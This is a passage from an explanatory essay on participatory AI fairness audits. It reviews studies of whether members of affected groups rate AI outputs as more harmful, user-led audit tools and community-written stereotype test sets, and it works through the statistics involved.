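Finally, people who have a right to take part in an audit have no duty to do so. Widder points out that people harmed by AI often get neither pay nor recognition for describing their experience, while academics may earn a salary for collecting it. The virtual-reality developer had to do the research on diversity herself, on top of her job. An employee who has already explained the word "articulate" to several managers may prefer that the auditor read about it instead. An auditor who accepts the argument from standing should therefore pay people for their time and let them refuse.

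## Do members of the affected group detect more harm?

If the argument from knowledge is right, people exposed to a harm should recognise it in a system's outputs more often than other people. Researchers usually test this by comparing in-group raters, who belong to the group the outputs are about, with out-group raters, who do not. In-group raters flag more harm in some of these experiments and less in others. Most of the experiments recruit raters by group membership, not by experience of the harm, and few have an independent way to check whose judgement is right.

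### How much more group members flag

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment at Google DeepMind that comes close to a real audit. In January 2024, 225 red teamers, whose task was to try to make a chatbot produce harmful output, held 8,360 conversations with it. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation, including which rule to make the chatbot break and how hard to push. For the rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both, such as Black women.

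Other participants then read the conversations and judged on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule. These raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison. In-group raters said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, against 41% for out-group raters. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which chance could easily explain. But a study needs about 4,250 independent ratings from each side for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, so this result does not rule one out. (The paper gives two different out-group rates for the rules combined, 30% and 39%, so the separate figures are safer.)

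The raters' written explanations suggest that in-group and out-group raters objected to different things. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, the kind of insult the employee heard in "articulate". Out-group raters more often objected when a user said something hateful and the chatbot failed to push back. They were also more likely to excuse a conversation because the chatbot had added a disclaimer.

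The gap is hard to attribute to experience of prejudice, because the targeted groups included men and White people. A White man judging an attack on White men, for example, counted as an in-group rater. The instructions may also have contributed. Raters read in them that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it because of their lived experience, and that this was why they had received the conversation. Reading this may have led them to look harder for a violation.

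Red teamers from the targeted group were no better at provoking the chatbot than outsiders. They got it to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference within the range of chance.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, compared how harmful different groups find AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, has ratings of 1,000 images from 637 people, recruited in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Raters saw each image with the prompt that produced it, then scored how harmful they found it and, separately, how harmful they thought other people would find it.

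If one picks a Black rater and a White rater at random, the probability that the Black rater gives the higher score for harm to self is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. This assumes that ties are split evenly, as is usual for this kind of test. For harm to others, the probability is 0.53. The probability that a randomly picked woman gives a higher score than a randomly picked man is 0.55 for harm to self and 0.52 for harm to others. The smaller gaps for harm to others suggest that part of the difference comes from how the images affected the raters themselves. If Black raters and women only knew more about which images hurt people, the gaps should be about as wide for both questions.

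The 0.57 also covers every kind of image in the set, including violent and sexual ones that have nothing to do with race. It shows that Black raters gave somewhat higher scores overall, but not that they noticed more harm in pictures of Black people.

A simulation with the same data gives a better idea of what an auditor might miss. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew a panel of five raters from one group and a panel of five from everyone else, and looked for images that one panel would usually call unsafe and the other safe. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images that the other panel passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the "bias" category. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

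They also compared their raters with people trained to apply a written safety policy and with two automated filters. The trained raters and both filters all rated the same 307 of the 450 bias images safe, and each missed many images that the diverse raters considered harmful. But nobody recorded the trained raters' race, age or gender, so they may have missed those images because of who they were or because the policy did not cover such images.

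### When outsiders flag more

Outsiders can also see harm where members of the group see none. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured errors in both directions. They asked 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 social media posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group. In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

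Suvarna and colleagues divide these disagreements into missed harm, where only the in-group calls a post toxic, and amplified harm, where only the out-group does. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, but missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. An auditor who replaced out-group raters with in-group raters would therefore flag fewer posts about some groups and more about others.

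One reason outsiders flag too much is that they may not recognise reclaimed words, old insults that members of a group now use for themselves with pride or affection. Someone who knows "queer" only as an insult, for example, may object when a gay man uses it to greet his friends. Software makes the same mistake. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments. Perspective was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

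Reclaimed words probably explain little of the amplified harm in ModelCitizens, though, because a reclaimed word is friendly partly because of who says it, and software wrote these posts. Suvarna and colleagues suggest instead that Americans have become more alert to prejudice against certain groups and so overestimate it. Another limitation of the synthetic data is that only 2,520 items were original posts, and the other 4,302 were versions of them with an invented conversation added. Adding the conversation reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups.

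The 27.5% disagreement rate is less striking than it looks, because panels of three often disagree by chance. Suppose everyone in both groups has a 30% chance of calling a post toxic. A panel of three deciding by majority would call it toxic 21.6% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 34% of the time (2 × 0.216 × 0.784). The disagreements also lean one way for posts about women and the other way for posts about Asian people, which is harder to explain by chance and so is better evidence that the groups differ.

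Goyal and colleagues asked three pools of American raters to judge the toxicity of 25,500 comments from news sites. The pools were African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment. On average the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, for example, the control pool would call about 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control pool and African American raters was not significant.

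Yet each of the two pools differed from the control pool by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. One of these comments sarcastically told someone that a suspect was not "brown enough" for them to call him a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic, but none of the five African American raters did, presumably because they read it as an attack on racism. Another comment pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white, and ended "Jus' sayin'". All five African American raters called this one toxic, and none of the control raters did.

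Such disagreements went both ways about equally often, so they cancelled out in the averages. Some must be due to chance, because two groups of five from the same pool would also sometimes differ by a point. Of the comments on which the pools disagreed strongly, 71% mentioned a group, compared with about 50% of those on which they agreed exactly. This fits with members reading comments about their own group differently, but comments about race and sexuality may also divide people within each pool.

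### Membership and experience

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured people's experience as well as their group membership. In the study, 100 Americans rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Most requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. The raters also answered questions about their background, values and experience of online abuse.

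Together, these traits explained about 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media were the two strongest predictors of higher harm ratings. The statistical procedure did not select race as a useful predictor.

This gives some support to the view that auditors should ask what people have been through as well as which group they belong to. But people who are quick to see harm may also be quick to describe their own past experiences as toxic, so the same disposition could explain both the ratings and the reported experience. With only 100 raters, the study could also have missed a modest effect of race. Most importantly, it covers prompts and not outputs. Being Black may affect how someone judges a chatbot's joke about Black people much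 more than how they judge a question about self-harm.

People also differed in consistent ways that their traits did not capture well. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when they gave it everyone's average ratings instead. An auditor who picks one Black rater to supply "the Black perspective" will learn more about that rater than about Black people in general.

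Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Who and What?*, which analyzed more than 205,000 ratings from four existing datasets of offensive comments. Their statistical models gave each rater and each comment its own baseline. Without these baselines, one very strict woman who rates hundreds of comments can make women in general look strict. The test in STAR compared simple percentages, so a few strict raters could account for part of its nine-point gap.

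In two of the datasets, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect on its own once the models included these baselines. In a third, the researchers split the raters randomly into two halves, and only one characteristic, a strong moral concern for protecting the vulnerable, had a clear effect in both halves. In the fourth, the only effects that held throughout were those of raters' opinions about the particular comment, such as whether a site should remove it, and these opinions measure nearly the same thing as the rating.

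The researchers found clearer effects when they matched the rater with the content. For example, women seemed to give higher scores than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution, and hateful words raised older people's scores more than younger people's. Maurer and colleagues advise getting many women to rate comments with slurs against women, and spending less effort on comments that nobody disputes. The particular effects are less certain than the general pattern, because only about half of them appeared in both halves of the third dataset. The method is also designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

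### How a small average effect can hide large differences

A rater's trait can explain very little of the variation in ratings and still matter a great deal for particular outputs. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs in an audit contain a coded insult that members of the group tend to recognise and outsiders do not, group membership could strongly affect the ratings of those 50 but explain little of the variation across all 1,000.

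| | Outputs | In-group raters flag | Out-group raters flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the coded insult | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| All others | 950 | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 32.5% | 29.5% |

With equal numbers of ratings from each side, the overall flagging rate is 31%, and each side is 1.5 percentage points away from it. The share of the variation that group membership explains is then

0.015² ÷ (0.31 × 0.69) ≈ 0.001

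or 0.1%. Even an analyst who knew which 50 outputs contained the insult, and allowed for the difference there, could attribute only 2.1% of the variation to membership. Yet on those outputs, in-group raters are four times as likely to object. If outsiders were the ones who over-flagged on 25 of the 50, the two totals would be identical and the average effect would be zero.

The choice of raters would greatly affect the audit's chance of catching the insult. Suppose the group makes up 13% of the population, and the auditor gives each output to five people chosen at random and follows the majority. An output containing the insult would then have about a 14% chance of failing the audit. If all five raters belonged to the group, the chance would be 94%.

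The auditor therefore has to compare the groups' ratings of each output, then have new raters judge the outputs with the largest gaps to rule out chance.

### Why flagging more does not mean being right

Weidinger and colleagues describe their in-group raters' higher flagging rate as greater "sensitivity". An auditor also needs to know whether the extra flags were correct. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are demeaning, and in-group raters flag 50 while out-group raters flag 41, as in the hate-speech result. With these totals, either group's accuracy could be high or low.

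| | Demeaning outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If members recognise more harm** | | | |
| In-group | 38 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 50 |
| Out-group | 29 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 41 |
| **If members are only stricter** | | | |
| In-group | 35 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 50 |
| Out-group | 35 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 41 |

To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to decide whose labels count as correct. Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group's verdict as correct by definition, so in ModelCitizens in-group raters collectively cannot be wrong, and "missed" and "amplified" harm are always the outsiders' mistakes. The same choice affects their test of training data. A model trained on in-group labels matched the correct labels on 75.2% of test posts, against 72.3% for one trained on out-group labels. But the correct labels also came from in-group raters, which gave the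 first model an advantage. A third model, trained on both groups' labels, scored 74.9%, only about two posts fewer than the first out of 669.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the DIVE ratings to measure how well higher scores from each group corresponded to more severe violations. The same ratings gave different results depending on the standard for severity. When the standard was the trained policy raters' verdicts, Latino and East Asian raters did worst. When it was the scores of everyone outside the group being assessed, Black raters did worst.

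An answer key based on the majority marks members of a minority as wrong whenever they notice something that most people miss. Mishra and colleagues suggest this may be why Black raters did badly by the crowd's standard, and they warn against using their measure to exclude any group. But inconsistent use of the scale by Black raters would produce the same result, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

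One way around this is to ask people to predict what others will say, since a prediction can be checked. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people predicted the judgements of men or of women and made larger errors when the target was the other gender. This is direct evidence that members know their own group's views better. However, the gap came mainly from women predicting men's judgements poorly, and the effect was weaker for men predicting women's. On this narrow task, that is the opposite of what standpoint theory would suggest.

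Researchers can also plant a bias, so they know the right answer in advance. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three such experiments, run online with 769 people and a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In one version, every happy face in the training data was White and every unhappy face was Black. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, and generally judged the system by its performance instead. But Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black.

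These experiments come closer than the rating studies to showing that members of an affected group detect more of the harm that is actually present. But the bias was a racial imbalance in a set of photographs, which a simple count would have revealed. The experiments leave open whether Black participants are also better at noticing harms that software cannot count.

### What a decisive experiment would need

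A decisive experiment would separate the effect of belonging to the group from the effect of experiencing the harm. For a hiring chatbot that might demean Black applicants, researchers could recruit Black people who have experienced racism at work, Black people who say they have not, White people who have seen it happen to close colleagues, and White people who have not. They should also recruit White people who have studied racism at work, to test whether outsiders can learn to recognise the harm. All the raters would judge the same outputs with the same instructions, which should not tell anyone that their background makes them a better judge.

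The answer key would have to come from someone other than the raters. For factual errors, such as a chatbot's wrong description of a Black college, the researchers could plant mistakes and check them against records. Records can't settle whether a phrase is demeaning, so for those judgments the researchers could ask a separate, much larger sample of Black people what each output implies, and have the raters predict the answers. The researchers should mark in the key where the sample was divided.

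Most of the outputs should be harmless, as they are in ordinary use. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are demeaning, and raters flag 95% of those and 20% of the rest, like the in-group raters in the first half of the table above. They would flag 190 demeaning outputs and 1,960 harmless ones. A test set in which 40% of outputs are demeaning could hide this problem, because most of the outputs the same raters flagged would be demeaning.

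The experiment should also let people search for harms that nobody has listed. Red teamers in STAR had little chance to show an advantage at this, because their instructions already named the rule to break and the group to target. Experience may help most in knowing what to look for. Researchers could give teams with different backgrounds the same chatbot and number of hours, with no list of rules. They could then mix the teams' findings and have the larger sample judge them without knowing which team found what.

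## Audits led by users and communities

Some people look for harms in AI systems without any auditor asking them to. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. The site automatically cropped pictures for previews, and the preview kept showing Madland's lighter-skinned face, even after he flipped the picture. Other users started testing the software. One popular test put Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, with white space between them. The preview had room for only one face, and it showed McConnell's whichever end he was at.

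Swapping the two men showed that their position didn't explain the result, but the men differ in more than skin colour, and the software could have been responding to a smile or a tie. Users tried other pictures and posted evidence for and against each other's theories. Within two weeks Twitter explained that the software kept the part of a picture that people were most likely to look at. The company apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the automatic cropping. Twitter had apparently tested the software for racial and gender bias before release and found none, according to Lam, Pan and colleagues in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*.

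Hong Shen and others named this kind of activity "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues studied 17,984 tweets from the cropping case and three others, including one in which customers complained that the Apple Card gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. The tweets played five roles: proposing an explanation, collecting evidence, spreading the word, adding context and expressing anger. Li and colleagues think spreading the word and expressing anger were especially important in getting companies to respond.

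At least three of the four cases led to some change. But the researchers chose cases that had already attracted a lot of attention, so the study can't show how often such complaints lead to no change. Attention also doesn't show that a complaint is right. A couple's tweet about their different credit limits would spread just as fast if the difference came from their incomes or credit histories.

An audit is participatory if affected people take part in it. It is user-led or community-led if they also choose what to test, as Twitter's users did. Researchers have since tried to make such audits more systematic, and have usually taken over some of the choices in doing so.

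### How people look for problems

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how 23 people look for harmful behavior in algorithmic systems. In hour-long interviews, participants searched Google Images for harmful results while thinking aloud. They then kept a diary for two weeks, reporting problems in any system they used, and some of the cases were discussed in group workshops. The diaries produced 160 reports with evidence, covering race, gender, religion, disability, body type and several other characteristics.

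DeVos and colleagues divide the process into three stages. People first get an idea of where to look, then work out whether what they see is biased and harmful, and finally try to do something about it. The idea often comes from their own experience of prejudice. A Black woman whose manager has criticised her natural hair, for example, might think of searching for "unprofessional hairstyles". Users who ran this search some years earlier found mostly pictures of Black women, but they did not when they searched for "professional hairstyles".

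Making sense of a result is harder. The search engine might have learned the stereotype, or the pictures might come from articles that criticise it. Someone working alone may settle on the first explanation that fits, and DeVos and colleagues found group discussion invaluable at this stage.

The findings of such an audit also depend on who volunteers. No applicants described themselves as very conservative, and the study had half as many men as women, although the researchers invited every man who applied. Paying for each report might have encouraged people to submit weak ones. But pay was capped at $30 each, which covered six reports per person or 138 in total, so participants submitted at least 22 of the 160 reports without pay.

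### Tools for turning a hunch into evidence

A developer can easily dismiss one bad result as a fluke. To show a pattern, a user may need to label thousands of outputs, which few people have time for. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a web tool called IndieLabel to do most of this work. They tested it on Perspective, the software for scoring toxic comments. An audit goes as follows:

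1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The set includes extra comments close to the line between toxic and acceptable.
2. The tool estimates how the same person would rate thousands of other comments. To do this it uses the individual ratings in Perspective's training data. If the auditor's answers resemble those of certain earlier raters, it expects them to agree on other comments too.
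3. The auditor chooses a topic, such as comments containing a particular word, and sees a chart of where Perspective's scores differ from their own estimated ratings.
4. They read the comments behind the chart, select examples and explain in a report what Perspective got wrong.

The second step takes about 30 seconds, and an audit of several topics takes about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022). The researchers chose to audit Perspective, and 17 people without technical training chose the topics. Together, the participants found the same kinds of problems that experts had found earlier, as well as some that experts had paid little attention to. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged too many comments that used reclaimed slurs or discussed sexual assault.

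Participants disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when a comment used it as an insult, while others thought nobody should use it. A single "toxic" label would have hidden this disagreement, and the developer has to decide which view to follow.

The second step is the weak point because the tool has little to base its estimates on if few of the original raters shared an auditor's outlook. Such an auditor may be the person most needed for the audit. The auditor will notice some errors when reading the comments. But if the tool wrongly estimates that the auditor would agree with Perspective about a comment, the chart won't mark it as a disagreement and the auditor may never read it.

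Lam and colleagues later released IndieLabel to the public, with a way to send reports to a database of flaws in AI systems. An entry in the database does not require the developer to act. Lam told Stanford HAI that when a developer won't cooperate, users have to rely on public pressure.

Image generators need a different tool, because they produce pictures instead of scores. *WeAudit* (2025) describes one in which the auditor enters two prompts and sees the pictures side by side. For example, someone who compares "a nurse" with "a doctor" may notice a pattern that isn't obvious in either set alone. The tool also offers 50 worked examples, shows other users' reports, and provides a form for describing the harm. Other people then check the report.

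Over three weeks, 45 students used the tool to audit Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and submitted 164 reports. The researchers chose the generator, and the students chose their own prompts. About 74% of the reports used the side-by-side comparison. Most of the tags concerned race and gender, and some students copied the worked examples. Problems with race and gender may have been the generator's most common faults, or students may have learned to look for them, because worked examples show beginners what a finding looks like but also suggest what to find.

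Both tools require people to set time aside for auditing. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) instead collected reports on ordinary use of ChatGPT. Its browser extension adds a short form where users describe a conversation, what they wanted from it and how it went, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and link to the full transcript. In a two-week trial, 26 students at a US university submitted 206 reports, 194 of which the researchers could analyse.

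Students' average satisfaction was 4.19, but by their accounts 45 of the conversations, or 23%, had failed in some way. One student gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-up messages and noted that about a tenth of it was inaccurate. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without. A developer who took long conversations as a sign of interest would misread some of them.

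The trial measured whether ChatGPT did what students wanted, not whether it treated groups differently, so it was not a fairness audit. The 23% is also not ChatGPT's failure rate, because students chose which conversations to report and could only report errors they noticed. The method could still help with fairness audits. A community can replace the form's questions with its own, and developers can reproduce a problem much more easily from a complaint with the whole conversation attached than from a general one.

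### Audits in which the organisers set the task

In three studies published in 2026, the organisers chose what participants would examine. This makes the answers easier to compare but shows less about what people would have looked for on their own.

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes PHAWM, a project that provides tools and methods for people without AI expertise to audit AI systems. It also reports three workshops that applied this approach to search rankings. The researchers set up a Wikipedia search engine for the 21 participants, many of them students, to test, and chose the searches. Participants set their own standards by first writing down what they wanted from search results, such as relevance, accuracy and a lack of bias.

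The first search was for "famous doctor". A simple keyword ranking gave poor results and scored 0.09 on a standard measure of how close relevant results are to the top, where 1 is perfect. An AI ranking that took account of meaning gave mostly biographies and scored 1. Participants also preferred the AI ranking, but one wrote "All dead? All men?" about it and added that the doctors were mostly European. The relevance score did not reflect any of this. An auditor who thought to count the doctors by sex and country would have found the skew toward European men just as easily.

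Later the researchers planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney. This moved it from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants at first accepted the list, and questioned the biography only after facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely.

Rezk and colleagues suggest that participants had come to trust the AI ranking after seeing it do much better than the keyword one. This is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so people who had never seen the earlier results might have missed the biography too. Either way, using a system doesn't automatically make people alert to its faults. Here, trust in a system that usually works may have made them less alert.

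In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people could identify who is at risk from a system. They recruited 110 people online and gave each descriptions of up to three of 13 public-sector systems, such as one that ranked applicants for public housing and one that flagged pupils who were falling behind. Participants ticked the groups that each system might harm, and the researchers compared these answers with their own list.

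In 81.5% of cases, participants ticked at least one group on the researchers' list, and on average they found 51.6% of the listed groups. The 51.6% is hard to interpret because ticking half the boxes at random would give about the same result. The differences between groups are more informative. Participants ticked race or national origin more than 85% of the time when it was listed, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status.

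Participants also ticked groups that the researchers had not listed for any system, such as veterans. Jackson and colleagues call these "false positives", in quotation marks, and suggest that people may have been applying general ideas about who is vulnerable. They may be right, but a community audit is supposed to find harms that experts have overlooked, and scoring participants against the experts' list counts every such discovery as an error. To distinguish discoveries from general assumptions, the researchers would need to ask each participant what might happen to a veteran, then check whether it could.

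None of the demographic characteristics tested, including minority status, had a significant effect on how risky participants thought a mistake would be. This resembles the small average differences between raters in earlier experiments. But these participants were judging systems that mostly did not affect them. They had also seen sample answers from a fictional social worker who cared about housing and employment, which may explain some of their concern about poverty.

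The participants in *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) had a closer connection to the harms being audited. Sixteen queer people at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference, formed four groups, and each group audited one kind of system: a mental-health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot funded by personalised advertising, software that removes sexually explicit images, and the labelling work that trains such software. The organisers chose the four cases and supplied a scheme for classifying harms that two researchers had devised for the risks children face online.

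| Category | What it covers | Example from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces, labels, removes or promotes | Software flags drag performers' pictures as sexually explicit |
| Conduct | Behaviour that a system enables or makes normal | A chatbot company uses what people say about coming out to target advertising at them |
| Contact | Connections that a system creates or breaks | Removing posts cuts young people off from the only queer community they have |
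| Contract | The terms on which people use a system or work on it | Creators can't find out why a platform removed a picture, or challenge the decision |

The scheme drew participants' attention to harms that fairness metrics rarely cover. For example, a company could show queer and straight users the same advertisements and still exploit what both groups had told its chatbot in confidence.

In all four cases, participants traced harms back to how someone had defined the problem or collected the data. But every group used the same worksheet, which asked about each stage of development in turn, with questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues accept that this may explain why the groups reached similar conclusions. Participants also said that a flawed chatbot may be better than nothing for a young person who cannot safely see a therapist, a point that a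 form for listing harms would not have prompted.

The groups had only 30 minutes for the analysis. All the participants had both a background in AI and experience of being queer, so it is unclear which kind of knowledge produced the findings. Pranav and colleagues write that it takes lived experience to recognise that a chatbot has learned to treat queer identities as an illness, but a historian of psychiatry might recognise it too.

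None of these three audits identified a product for a developer to fix. One tested a search engine that the researchers ran themselves, one used simplified descriptions, and one covered types of system rather than particular products.

### Letting the community choose the system

Zhao and colleagues point out that tool builders have paid more attention to individual users than to particular communities. A community may also be worried about a system that no researcher has thought of auditing. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* sets out a four-step method that starts with this worry. Community members first identify a system that is harming them, such as software that rejects their loan applications. Auditors then interview those affected, study how the system works, find out who is responsible for it and check which laws apply.

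In the third step, the community helps collect evidence. Members might submit records of their dealings with the system or help design experiments on it. The fourth step is to use the results in a public campaign, proposals to regulators or a lawsuit. Unlike IndieLabel and WeAudit, the method therefore doesn't depend on the developer wanting to read a report.

A separate Eticas Foundation page, also titled *Community-Led AI Audits*, lists an audit of RisCanvi, a tool for assessing whether prisoners will reoffend. Few prisoners could install a browser extension to record how such a tool assesses them, so an auditor who wants their accounts probably has to interview them.

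A group that wants to stop a system has a reason to submit only its worst cases. That is acceptable when the aim is to find out what can go wrong. But to claim that the system treats its members worse on average, the group needs records from everyone who dealt with the system or a fair sample of them. It should also decide how to analyse the records before anyone sees the results.

### Checking the reports

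A developer who receives a report needs to know what the user entered, what the system produced, what is wrong with the output and how often the problem occurs. Users can usually supply the first three, but they are poor judges of frequency because they remember and report the outputs that look wrong.

Suppose an image generator chooses a man or a woman at random for each picture and shows four pictures per prompt. In one set out of eight, all four people will be the same sex (2 × 1/2⁴ = 1/8). If 45 students try 20 prompts each, about 112 of the 900 sets will look biased by chance. The students might report all 112 in good faith, and the developer would not hear about the other 788.

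The developer can easily detect these false alarms by generating 40 new pictures for each reported prompt. An unbiased generator would produce 30 or more people of one sex for only about two prompts in a thousand, while one that shows women 90% of the time would almost always produce at least 30 women. The developer must leave the original four pictures out of the count, because the student reported them for looking biased.

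Somebody has to judge whether a picture is demeaning, because repeating the prompt can't settle it. For *WeAudit*, 84 crowdworkers checked students' reports. Agreement was about 80%, but some of the harms were missed by most of the checkers. A developer that dropped every report a majority rejected would have lost those harms too. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, who were also concerned that relying on majority votes could hide the biases an audit is meant to find.

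Choosing auditors from the affected group should help, but group membership only roughly predicts how harmful someone will consider an example of bias. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, found that people from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups rated examples of bias as more harmful, but people from marginalised races did not. Having experienced discrimination and having friends or relatives in a marginalised group also affected the ratings.

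A developer could also test whether checkers can learn from a user's report. Half of the checkers would see only the picture, and the other half would also read the user's explanation. If the second group agrees with the report much more often, the explanation may have taught them to see the harm, or they may just be deferring to the user. To find out which, the developer could show both groups new pictures without explanations. If the second group learned from the explanation, they should find the same fault in the new pictures more often than the first group does.

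Companies may have reasons not to audit their systems too closely. Deng and colleagues' interviewees mentioned bad publicity, legal and privacy risks, and profit motives that work against protecting small groups. Some wanted users' reports partly as evidence to persuade coworkers that a problem was real. Interviewees also found it hard to guide users without passing on their own team's blind spots. STAR's detailed instructions to its red teamers carry the same risk.

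### Whether these audits find what technical audits miss

The usual case for involving users and communities is that they find harms that technical audits overlook. Hardly any study has tested this by running both kinds of audit on the same system. Pranav and colleagues say that they did not do this and therefore can't show that their method finds anything a technical audit would miss.

The Twitter case is the closest thing to a test of whether users notice bias that technical audits miss. The company's own check apparently found no bias, but users then noticed some, and researchers who later measured the software's effects by race and gender confirmed a disparity. But people remember this case because the users turned out to be right. Nobody has counted how often a technical audit has found bias that users had never noticed, as happened with the health-care software that favoured White patients.

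IndieLabel allows another partial comparison between users and experts, because experts had already audited Perspective. Its 17 users found the main problems the experts had found, as well as others. But the experts had worked earlier and for different purposes, and they might have found the additional problems if asked to do another audit.

A proper comparison would give a technical team and a community team the same system, budget and access, and have other people judge their findings blind. Suppose each team has 20 confirmed problems and eight of them are the same, so that together they have found 32. The technical team has found eight of the community team's 20, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all problems, there must be about 50:

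total ≈ 20 × 20 / 8 = 50

That would leave about 18 problems that neither team found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the problems one team finds are no more or less likely than the rest to be found by the second team. The true total is higher than 50 if some problems are so obvious that everyone notices them, and lower if each team tends to find what the other misses.

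The 12 problems that only the community team found would not be enough to prove the method's value, because a second technical team would also find problems the first had missed. The experiment needs that second technical team for comparison. If it found ten new problems for the same money, involving the community would have found two more. The developer would also have to look at what the problems were, because two insults that thousands of people see every day could matter more than ten rare errors.

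## Test sets written with communities and models used in place of people

A community audit tests one system at one time, and few auditors can bring local people together for every new model. Researchers have tried two easier ways to use community knowledge. One is to turn it into test items that anyone can rerun. The other is to have a language model answer as a community member or judge outputs in a member's place.

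### From a stereotype to a score

Many test sets for stereotypes contain pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Suppose some musicians want to know whether a language model has absorbed the joke that drummers are always late. They could build a test item as follows:

1. Musicians write down what people say about them, and several drummers mention lateness.
2. A writer turns this into "Drummers arrive late" and pairs it with a contrast, "Violinists arrive late".
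3. Drummers who took no part in the first step say whether they know the stereotype, and violinists say whether people tell the same joke about them.
4. A program checks which sentence fits the model's expectations better.

The last step uses the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word. Suppose the figures are:

| First word | Probability of "arrive" next | Probability of "late" after that | Both |
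|---|---|---|---|
| Drummers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Violinists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The model gives "arrive late" twice the probability after "Drummers", so this pair counts toward the stereotype. The calculation leaves out the probability of the first word, because including it would favor the more common word. The bias score is the percentage of pairs that count toward the stereotype, however small the difference in probability. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

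In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) used this method to test models for prejudice against LGBTQ+ people. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, read all the answers and extracted 182 phrases. They then combined the phrases with names, identities and 11 sentence patterns to make 45,540 sentence pairs. The large total comes mostly from this combining, since the community supplied only the 182 phrases. All 20 models scored above 50, with an average of 66.5, which means they favored the stereotypical sentence about twice as often as the alternative.

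Those models, such as BERT and GPT-2, are now old. Auditors often can't calculate the same score for newer commercial models, because many chat services don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to text. Auditors have to ask the models questions instead, which makes it hard to say whether models have improved since 2023.

### Who writes the items

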